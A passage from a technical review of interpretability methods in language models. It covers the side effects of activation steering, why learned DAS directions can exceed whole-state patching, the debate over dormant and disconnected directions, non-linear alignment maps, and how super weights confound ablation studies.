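- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
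- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The remaining three cover how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues orient every metric so that higher is better and compute

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{before}} - x_j^{\text{after}}}{s_j},$$

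where $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$ and $s_j$ is the width of its scale. A composite degradation of 0.10 means that the scores fell by an average of 10% of their scales. An average of this kind can hide a severe loss on one metric.

On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompting baseline without also causing more composite side effects. In that baseline, another language model writes a short prompt for each concept. The most competitive activation method was A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength from token to token. On the 9B model, at the strength with the best balance of concept, relevance and fluency, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite degradation of 0.12. On the 2B model, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points, with a degradation of 0.11. Methods with adjustable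 strength generally caused more side effects as they expressed the concept more strongly.

Some users may still prefer A-PSR, which expresses concepts more strongly than prompting but does more damage. The comparison depends slightly on the weight given to each side effect. Yang and colleagues redrew the weights a million times, and in more than 99.8% of draws on each model, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they favoured draws that put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% for the small model and 92% for the large one.

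A language model assigns the scores for concept expression, relevance and fluency. In an earlier validation of the same judging prompts, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as human ratings correlated with each other (0.57). That level of agreement is adequate for averages over thousands of answers but weak for any single answer.

Methods that train their intervention generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute a direction from activation statistics. Optimizers are good at finding damaging interventions, but several of these methods probably avoid them because they train the model to produce example responses that express the concept. Unlike Mack's objective, this penalizes gibberish.

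### The same push in another language

A researcher who tests a vector on one kind of prompt may underestimate the damage it does on another. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then used that strength on the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for five methods on the 2B model. Scores range from 0 to 2, and changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

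| Method | Concept gain: English / others | Loss of relevance: English / others | Loss of fluency: English / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

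HyperSteer, in which a second network generates the vector from a description of the concept, kept its full effect in the other languages, but its loss of fluency nearly tripled. The simplest method, which adds the average difference between two sets of activations, showed the same pattern. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 lost more relevance outside English and 9 lost more fluency. FLAS, which moves activations in several small steps, was an exception because it lost much of its effect. On both models, A-PSR lost less fluency in the other languages than in English.

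Anyone who measured only the concept would conclude that HyperSteer works equally well in all five languages. The results also fit the theory of steering strength, in which the best strength differs from prompt to prompt, so a fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

### The case for steering

Moderate steering can leave most of a model's abilities intact. In the English part of the language test on the 9B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.41 points and lowered relevance by 0.20 and fluency by 0.10, each scored out of 2. Prompting lowered relevance and fluency by only 0.04 each, but raised concept expression by less, 1.08 points. Even the default Auto Steer setting did little harm for some requests. When Sprejer and colleagues asked the 8B model to be concise or diplomatic, it answered 60.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.1% without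 steering.

Weak steering can improve other scores. Yang and colleagues found that some gentle pushes raised the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU, and that reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. They take this as a sign that the concept and the tested ability are entangled in the model. Such gains are compatible with the proof that steering raises cross-entropy, because the proof concerns a perfectly trained model's average performance on its training text, and one test can improve while that average gets worse.

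Steering also lets an operator control strength directly, which prompting does not. An operator who wants slightly more caution can raise $\alpha$ a little, whereas rewording a prompt may change the behaviour by an unpredictable amount. The adjustable methods can also produce stronger concept expression than the prompting baseline did.

That control is useful only if the researcher uses something other than the effect to decide where to stop. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt, and searching only below it. Within that range, the researcher would choose the strength at which the output most expresses the concept while the rise in cross-entropy stays under a set limit.

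## Learned directions that do more than the network does

A direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) can change a model's answer as intended and leave its text fluent. But the change may be larger than any the network produces at that point by itself, or may come through a pathway the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Either way, the effect can mislead a researcher about where the model stores information.

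### How DAS trains a direction

DAS starts with a hypothesis about the steps by which a model solves a task. GPT-2, for example, can complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It might first work out whether the repeated name came first or second, and then give the other name. If so, some part of its activations should hold the position of the repeated name, and changing only that part should make the model give the wrong name. DAS searches for such a part as follows:

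1. Take two prompts, a base and a source, in which the repeated name has different positions. Work out what the hypothetical procedure would answer on the base prompt if it used the position from the source prompt. In the example, this target answer is "John".
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations at one site (a layer and token position).
3. Multiply both activations by a matrix $W$, which re-expresses them in new coordinates. Replace a few of the base's new coordinates with the source's, then convert back.
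4. Let the later layers compute from the altered activation. The usual loss is the cross-entropy of the target answer.
5. Adjust $W$ to lower the loss, leave the model's own weights alone, and repeat over many pairs.

Grant and colleagues write the patched activation as

$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,W h_{\text{base}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the replaced coordinates and zeros elsewhere. If $W$ is a rotation and the researcher replaces a single coordinate, this reduces to the earlier formula for patching along one direction of length 1, here written $d$:

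$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + (d\cdot\Delta)\,d, \qquad \Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}.$$

Researchers then test the direction on new pairs. They report either the average change in the logit difference or the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the model gives the target answer.

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the patched model assigns the target answer a probability of 1. The unpatched model may assign that answer a much lower probability on the source prompt, so the optimizer can keep lowering the loss after the patch has matched the model's ordinary behaviour.

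### Why a part can outweigh the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz set out to explain why DAS scores higher in some published results than copying the network's whole state. In Pythia-1.4b, a single DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state at the same site scores 100%. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating grammatical information, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state. If these scores measured what the network does, part of its state would contribute more than the whole state.

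The explanation uses a first-order approximation, in which the output responds in proportion to any movement of the state. Let $z$ be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and let $w$ be the gradient of $z$ at the midpoint between the two states. The gradient gives the rise in $z$ per unit of movement along each coordinate. Whole-state patching moves the state by $\Delta$, so its effect is $w\cdot\Delta$. Patching along $d$ moves the state by $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

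$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Averaging over many pairs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e(d)] = d^\top M d, \qquad M = \operatorname{sym}\,\mathbb{E}[w\Delta^\top],$$

where $\operatorname{sym} A = \tfrac12(A + A^\top)$. The average effect of whole-state patching is the trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries.

If the researcher splits the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the trace of $M$. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only when the others have a negative combined effect, pushing the answer back. The largest effect a single direction can have is the largest eigenvalue of $M$, and the matching eigenvector achieves it. An objective that keeps rewarding a larger average effect selects this eigenvector, whether or not it corresponds to anything the researcher was looking for.

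Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. The input changes only the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1,0)$, but the output responds equally to both, so $w = (1,1)$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with trace 1 and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. The best direction lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, at 22.5 degrees to each.

| Patch | Movement of the state | Effect |
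|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Remainder | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The best direction has the largest effect because it moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The remainder undoes that movement. Patching along the first coordinate alone, which contains the information, gives an effect of exactly 1.

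If $w$ is instead $(0,1)$, the output does not depend on the only coordinate that the input changes, so patching the whole state has no effect. But patching along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes moves the state by $(1/2, 1/2)$ and has an effect of 1/2. A researcher who saw only the effect of the learned direction would conclude that the network uses this site to produce its answer, although nothing that the input changes there reaches the output.

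How far the best direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. If every pair shares the same $w$ up to scale, and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the average change, the ratio is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\operatorname{tr} M} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. An angle of 45 degrees gives the 1.207 of the example. In real models, for tasks with two fixed answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output. At that angle the ratio is about 3.3.

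### What happens when only the objective changes

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks that covered grammar, sentiment, facts and names. They began with the last state before the output. All information from the input passes through that state to reach the output, so whole-state patching there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. This is the total effect $T$. The effect of DAS with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. In the paper's running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given a short film review, and the learned direction moved its answer by 2.98 $T$.

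They then trained DAS again from the same starting directions, using the squared difference between each pair's effect and its total effect as the loss, which penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. The resulting effects were typically within 3% of $T$. This is strong evidence that the excess comes from the objective, since the model, the data and the kind of intervention were the same.

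Overfitting to the training sentences doesn't explain the excess either. On a name-completion task with unfamiliar sentence templates, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases, but the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction from the training ones. A second feature that pushes the answer in the opposite direction could also make the whole state's effect look weak. For example, CausalGym's pairs for subject–verb agreement change the noun as well as its number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt those pairs to change only the number, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases.

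Inside the network, no reference value is known in advance, because information can reach the output by several routes and most sites carry only some of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of patching the whole state at each site. The DAS effect was significantly larger at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites in the six smallest models. For example, at layer 10, copying the whole state at the word "cherished" in the film review moved the answer by 0.09 $T$, while the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 $T$. A site may contribute more when another part of the sentence also changes, so they computed a more generous reference that allows for this. That reference was 0.10 $T$, and the DAS effect was still 8.5 times as large.

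Most of that excess came through attention. The learned direction made the last word attend more to "cherished", which whole-state patching did not do. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their unpatched values, the DAS effect fell from 0.86 to 0.09 $T$. The first-order theory is less accurate here than at the last state. It predicted only roughly which sites would show the largest excess, with an average rank correlation of 0.62, and at 4,894 sites at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum.

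The choice of target also matters more inside the network. A single site there usually produces only part of the total effect $T$, so training DAS to reproduce all of $T$ no longer worked. The typical excess was 0.09 $T$, almost as large as the 0.11 $T$ with cross-entropy. Training DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same site brought most effects close to the whole-state value.

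### Published scores reconsidered

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the seven methods in the CausalGym benchmark with whole-state patching and found that only DAS, the one trained to change the output, consistently beat it. The released code swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published results, and the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code, the scores for average differences and linear classifiers rose close to the whole-state score on the affected tasks, while DAS stayed above it.

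At the sites where DAS scored highest, it beat whole-state patching by a margin as large as its entire lead, so finding better sites cannot explain that lead. CausalGym's own control also weakens the case for DAS. The benchmark subtracts each method's score on a version of the task with arbitrary labels, and after this subtraction DAS beat whole-state patching on the typical task in only the two smallest of nine models.

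CausalGym's conclusions about how information moves through the network held up better. The benchmark had traced a path for words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped the information flow again in Pythia-1b, and the same path appeared where whole-state patching had its largest effects.

The sentiment direction's 109.8% may not need an explanation, because the true value could be below 100%. Three reruns of the original code gave an average of 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The code also trained the direction on one word and then patched it at every position, so the training objective never rewarded a large effect at the site that produced the score.

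### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, use the more generous reference that allows another part of the sentence to change too.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
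3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The procedure needs at most five patched runs of the model per test pair and no gradients. For the film review, whose adjective is "sweet", it gives these results, with effects in multiples of $T$:

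| Site | DAS effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | DAS effect, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "I" in layer 16, the direction moves the answer slightly although the whole state doesn't. Such sites were common (4,300 across the six small models), but the learned effects there were mostly small (median 0.04 $T$).

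A direction can be wrong even if its ratio is below one. In the example with $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$, patching along a direction at 60 degrees to $\Delta$ moves the state by $(0.25, 0.43)$, for an effect of 0.68 and a ratio below one. Nearly two thirds of that effect comes from the second coordinate, which the input never changes. A low ratio also doesn't count against a direction, because the reference may include an effect that the site has only in combination with another part of the sentence.

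Whole-state patching also has limits as a reference. It involves no training, so optimization can't inflate its effect, but copying one site's state into another run can still create a combination of states that no prompt produces. In Pythia-410m, copying the layer 14 states at the adjective and the verb moved the answer by 120.3% of $T$, further than replacing the whole input did. The generous reference also misses effects that need three or more parts of the sentence to change together, because it adds only one other part.

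### Disconnected and dormant directions

A direction can also pass the size comparison and still change the output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2023 with the sum of two perpendicular directions. Activity along one, called causally disconnected, differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect later layers. Activity along the other, called dormant, can change the output but hardly differs between the prompts. When a researcher patches along the sum, the difference in the disconnected component determines how far the state moves, but the state moves along both directions. The patch therefore changes the dormant component, which changes the output.

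Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions turns $(1,0,1)$ into $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, the correct answer for the source. But the patch gets this answer by changing the second number, which is 0 on every real input, and it doesn't change the third. Whole-state patching also gives 5, so the ratio is exactly one and the three-step check would not flag the patch.

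Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They trained DAS to find the position of the repeated name at two sites: inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A removal of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

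| Patch | MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8 | 123.6 |
| DAS direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

In the MLP, copying the whole state slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but copying only the part along the learned direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect on the MLP's output. A direction can easily include such a part because the MLP compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions that don't affect its output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that the effect is weak evidence of what this MLP had learned.

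The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and its cosine similarity with the direction the relevant attention heads respond to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider it faithful to the model's computation. But its effect also exceeds that of the whole state by 17 percentage points, so it is inflated by Tanyel and Ayvaz's definition, which concerns the size of an effect and can include directions that represent the right information.

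The same problem may explain why editing a fact works even in layers that don't appear to store it. For example, researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by slightly changing one MLP's weights. Makelov and colleagues proved that patching along a single direction has an equivalent weight edit at the token in question. A successful edit may therefore activate a dormant pathway, in which case it doesn't show where the fact was stored.

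### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes the developers of DAS, rejects the word "illusion". It argues that removing the disconnected part can make a correct direction look wrong. In the copying network, $(0,0,1)$ is the right direction because the third number carries the signal. Yet it has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, because raising the third number while lowering the second by half as much leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

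A patch's effect grows with the square of the vector's length. Without its disconnected part, the correct direction has a length of about 0.45 and keeps only 20% of its effect, while the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the vector to length 1 would make their objection stronger, but rescaling brings the output back to 5. The test still can't separate the two directions in this network, because they are identical once the disconnected parts are removed and the vectors are rescaled, so both pass. Wu and colleagues are therefore right about the test's failure in the example that introduced the idea. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and directions can differ in their connected parts.

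Wu and colleagues also doubt that DAS had found anything in the MLP. The patch made GPT-2 give the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the original task 91.6% of the time, and they interpret this as a failed search. They point out that a measure based on logits can show a large effect when behaviour hasn't changed. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. In that example the two names are almost equally likely from the start, whereas GPT-2 began with an average logit difference of 3.5. A 46.7% reduction lowers that by about 1.6, which cuts the odds in favour of the correct name by a factor of about five. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to the same task, and three with an effect of this size would change the answer.

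The objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and that many directions could do this without representing anything general about facts.

Both sides make concessions. Makelov and colleagues accept that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation of a network's behaviour, and that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel. They also show that the copying network can be described in rotated coordinates in which the illusory direction carries the signal. They still think cancellation is unlikely as a general account, because by their argument such directions should exist in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs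 took part in the task. They accept that DAS can find faithful directions, and recommend using it in the residual stream and checking the result by means other than its effect on the output. Wu and colleagues call the work valuable, support using measures other than interchange accuracy, and say they would regard these effects, if substantiated, as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

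The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the position of the repeated name. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any of this information. The two groups disagree about how to interpret an intervention that works there anyway. Comparing it with an intervention on the whole state shows how much of the effect the network produces at that site, which is none for the MLP, but can't settle the disagreement.

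### States that the model never reaches

Moving a dormant direction takes the model off-distribution by definition. Grant and colleagues, who distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones, used the Earth Mover's Distance to measure how far common interventions do this. The metric treats two sets of activations as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. They measured the distance between patched and natural activations, and used the distance of the natural activations from themselves as a baseline. Average-difference patching, DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstruction all exceeded the baseline.

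The distance doesn't show whether the departure did any harm, but a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed shows how it can. The network sorts inputs into class A or class B and chooses A whenever any of three units is active. Either the first or the second unit is active on natural A inputs, and none is active on natural B inputs. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a B input should turn it into an A, and the network does choose A for both B inputs in the example. But for one of them, the only active unit is the third, which is inactive on every natural input of either class. If the researcher moves the patched state back among the natural A states, this unit becomes inactive and the network no longer chooses A.

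A hidden route can also cause unexpected behavior that the original test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a number representing context to the network. When that number is below 0.75, the patched network outputs A, as intended. Between 0.75 and 1 it outputs C, although natural inputs never lead to C in that range. Ruling out such behavior would require testing every possible context.

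Adding a second term to the DAS loss can keep patched states closer to natural ones. For each patch, the term penalises the distance from the average of natural activations that have the combination of values the patched state is supposed to have. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering interchange accuracy. In a simpler setting with artificial data, training on a version of the new term alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions with smaller distances also worked better on classes they had not been trained on, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. This last result comes only from the artificial data.

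Grant and colleagues concede that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and that whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A departure that cancels out before the output is harmless to a claim about the output but may invalidate a claim about the layers in between. They also say that a smaller distance reduces but does not eliminate the risk of opening a hidden route. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that a DAS patch never moves the state further than whole-state patching does, so it can open such a route with a movement of ordinary size.

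### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS normally changes coordinates by a linear map, such as a rotation. But nothing in the underlying theory, which treats a network as implementing a procedure if interventions on the two match, requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match almost any network to almost any procedure for the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

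- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- every layer preserves enough information to identify the input
- some state at every layer would produce each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the procedure's steps
- the network solves the task

The second and third assumptions help explain why this is possible. If each input produces a different state, a flexible enough map can treat every combination of inputs as a separate case and send it to a state that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

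Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, even for networks that fail the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task, which only the 160-million and 410-million models had learned. With a map built from an eight-layer reversible network, interchange accuracy was close to 100% even in models with random weights. In the largest model, it stayed close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With a linear map, interchange accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task and approached 100% only at the end of training.

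In a second task, a small network compares two pairs of inputs, and where it appears to do the comparison depends on the kind of map used. Linear maps gave high accuracy in the first two layers and lower accuracy in the third, while non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in all three. For one of the three procedures tested, however, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were still too small.

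They concede that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. Constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and its states, which they describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They partly address this in their experiments by measuring accuracy on pairs they had not used for training.

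Allowing only linear maps makes it harder to fit an untrained network, but this is justified only if the model represents the information linearly. The restriction also doesn't prevent inflated effects. A single direction is about the simplest possible map, yet DAS used one to move Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer about three times as far as the model's whole last state did.

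## Ablation: parts that matter to everything

Ablation involves no training, but a researcher who removes each component in turn and keeps those whose removal does the most harm is still selecting by effect size. A common score for a component $c$ is the average drop in the log probability of the right answer:

$$\Delta(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x,\ c\ \text{removed})\big],$$

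where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ its right answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a drop of 1 nat divides the answer's probability by $e$.

Answering any question requires work unrelated to its subject, such as combining word fragments into words. Removing a component that does this work lowers the score on every task. The components that rank highest for arithmetic may therefore also rank highest for French grammar.

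### A single weight that ruins a model

In an extreme case, Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to write gibberish (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, November 2024). For comparison, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest of the others.

| | Original | One weight removed | 7,000 others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 |
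| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.7 | 1,211 | 6.1 |

This "super weight" is in an early MLP, where it helps produce one enormous activation that keeps the same size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Without the weight, probability shifts to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. A researcher who used this prompt to find where Llama-7B stores opposites would see a huge effect from a weight that has no particular connection with opposites. Restoring the activation without the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains only part of the damage.

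Later work found similar weak points in many models, often in groups. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ruined each of 21 models by setting between 3 and 45 neurons to zero. Three models with 70 billion parameters or more then scored zero on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions. Some of these were multiple-choice tests, where guessing would have scored above zero, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

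Removing components one at a time can miss a group whose joint removal breaks the model. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing any one of four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five other models, removing the two largest weights of the relevant kind had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues identify them by the activations they produce, not by size. Qin and colleagues ruined one of these five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by removing 11 neurons. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks,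 may be less fragile. Of those that Wesel (2025) tested in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when the candidate weights were set to zero.

A multiple-choice test can understate how badly an ablation damages a model. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers, and a model that can no longer write coherent text can still give the right answer the highest probability.

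A large ablation effect is also a poor guide to where to change a model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 weights of OLMo-1B that they had ranked as super weights by size, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once.

A few early parts may affect everything partly because of attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first layer's MLP output at only the first token prevented attention sinks from forming anywhere in Llama 3 8B. A small early change can therefore alter attention in every later layer.

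### What replaces the removed value

A network can't compute with a missing number, so every ablation replaces the component's output with some other value. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output from another prompt, which makes it a form of activation patching.

The choice matters most for a component whose output is large but nearly constant. Suppose a component outputs 101 on prompts whose answer is A and 99 on prompts whose answer is B, and the two kinds are equally common. On an A prompt, the three methods do the following:

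| Ablation | Inserted value | Change | When the component outputs this value itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −101 | Never |
| Mean | 100 | −1 | Never |
| Resample, from a B prompt | 99 | −2 | On B prompts |

Zero ablation removes the constant 100 along with the one unit that distinguishes A from B. If later layers depend on the constant, the effect will be enormous and have almost nothing to do with the answer. Llama-7B's super weight produces a nearly constant activation, so replacing that activation with its average at the same token position should do far less harm than replacing it with zero.

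All three methods can take the network off-distribution. Zero may be far from anything the component produces. An average lies among the real values but may not equal any of them, as the 100 in the example shows. If a component's outputs are spread around a circle, their average is at the centre, where there are no outputs. Resampling inserts a real value but, like other patches, can combine it with activations that never naturally occur with it. With resampling, the measured effect also depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. If both prompts have the same answer, the component may seem unimportant.

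### Five heads in GPT-2 small

A component can have an effect that is far above chance and replicates on new data, yet still be one the model needs for many tasks. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The heads in an attention layer work in parallel, each moving its own information between tokens. In the target task, the model saw four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each head in turn on 100 examples, chose the five that caused the largest drops in log probability, and measured them again on another 100.

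The first problem was in the code of an existing program that Huang audited. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a slice of the result after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output instead of one head's entire output. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

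With the correct method, removing one of the top five heads lowered the right word's log probability by an average of 0.412 nats on the second set of examples, which divides its probability by about 1.5. Huang compared this with two matched controls, each with 1,000 random draws of five heads, much as steering researchers compare a vector with random ones. The average drop was 0.029 nats for heads from anywhere in the model and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers as the top five. None of the 2,000 draws reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

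These controls rule out luck and show that the chosen heads matter more than most, but a component that every task depends on would pass them too. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that removing four neurons was enough to ruin LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, while removing the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. On any task, removing those four would have a much larger effect than a random control.

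To test specificity, Huang also ablated the same heads on simple addition and subtracted that drop from the drop on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the drop on addition was about 0.27 nats. About 77 of 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, although the drop on copying still far exceeded both controls.

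Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where general processing of the text probably happens. Their position alone doesn't explain their effect, since other heads in the same layers mattered much less. A weak difference between tasks also doesn't prove that the heads do only general work. Changes in nats may not be comparable between a task the model performs well and one it can't do, and Huang tried only one control task. However, the test did give a clear positive result in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, where ablating the top five heads worsened copying by 0.586 nats and addition by only about 0.09, a larger difference than in any of the random sets.

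Huang measured log probability because accuracy would have made the comparison meaningless. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the additions. An intervention that destroyed the model would lower copying accuracy by 99.5 points and look perfectly specific to copying, because addition accuracy was already zero and couldn't fall. The log probability of the right sum, which averaged −7.44, can still fall. Accuracy is also insensitive near the top of its range, since the right word's probability can drop from 90% to 55% without changing the answer.

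### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

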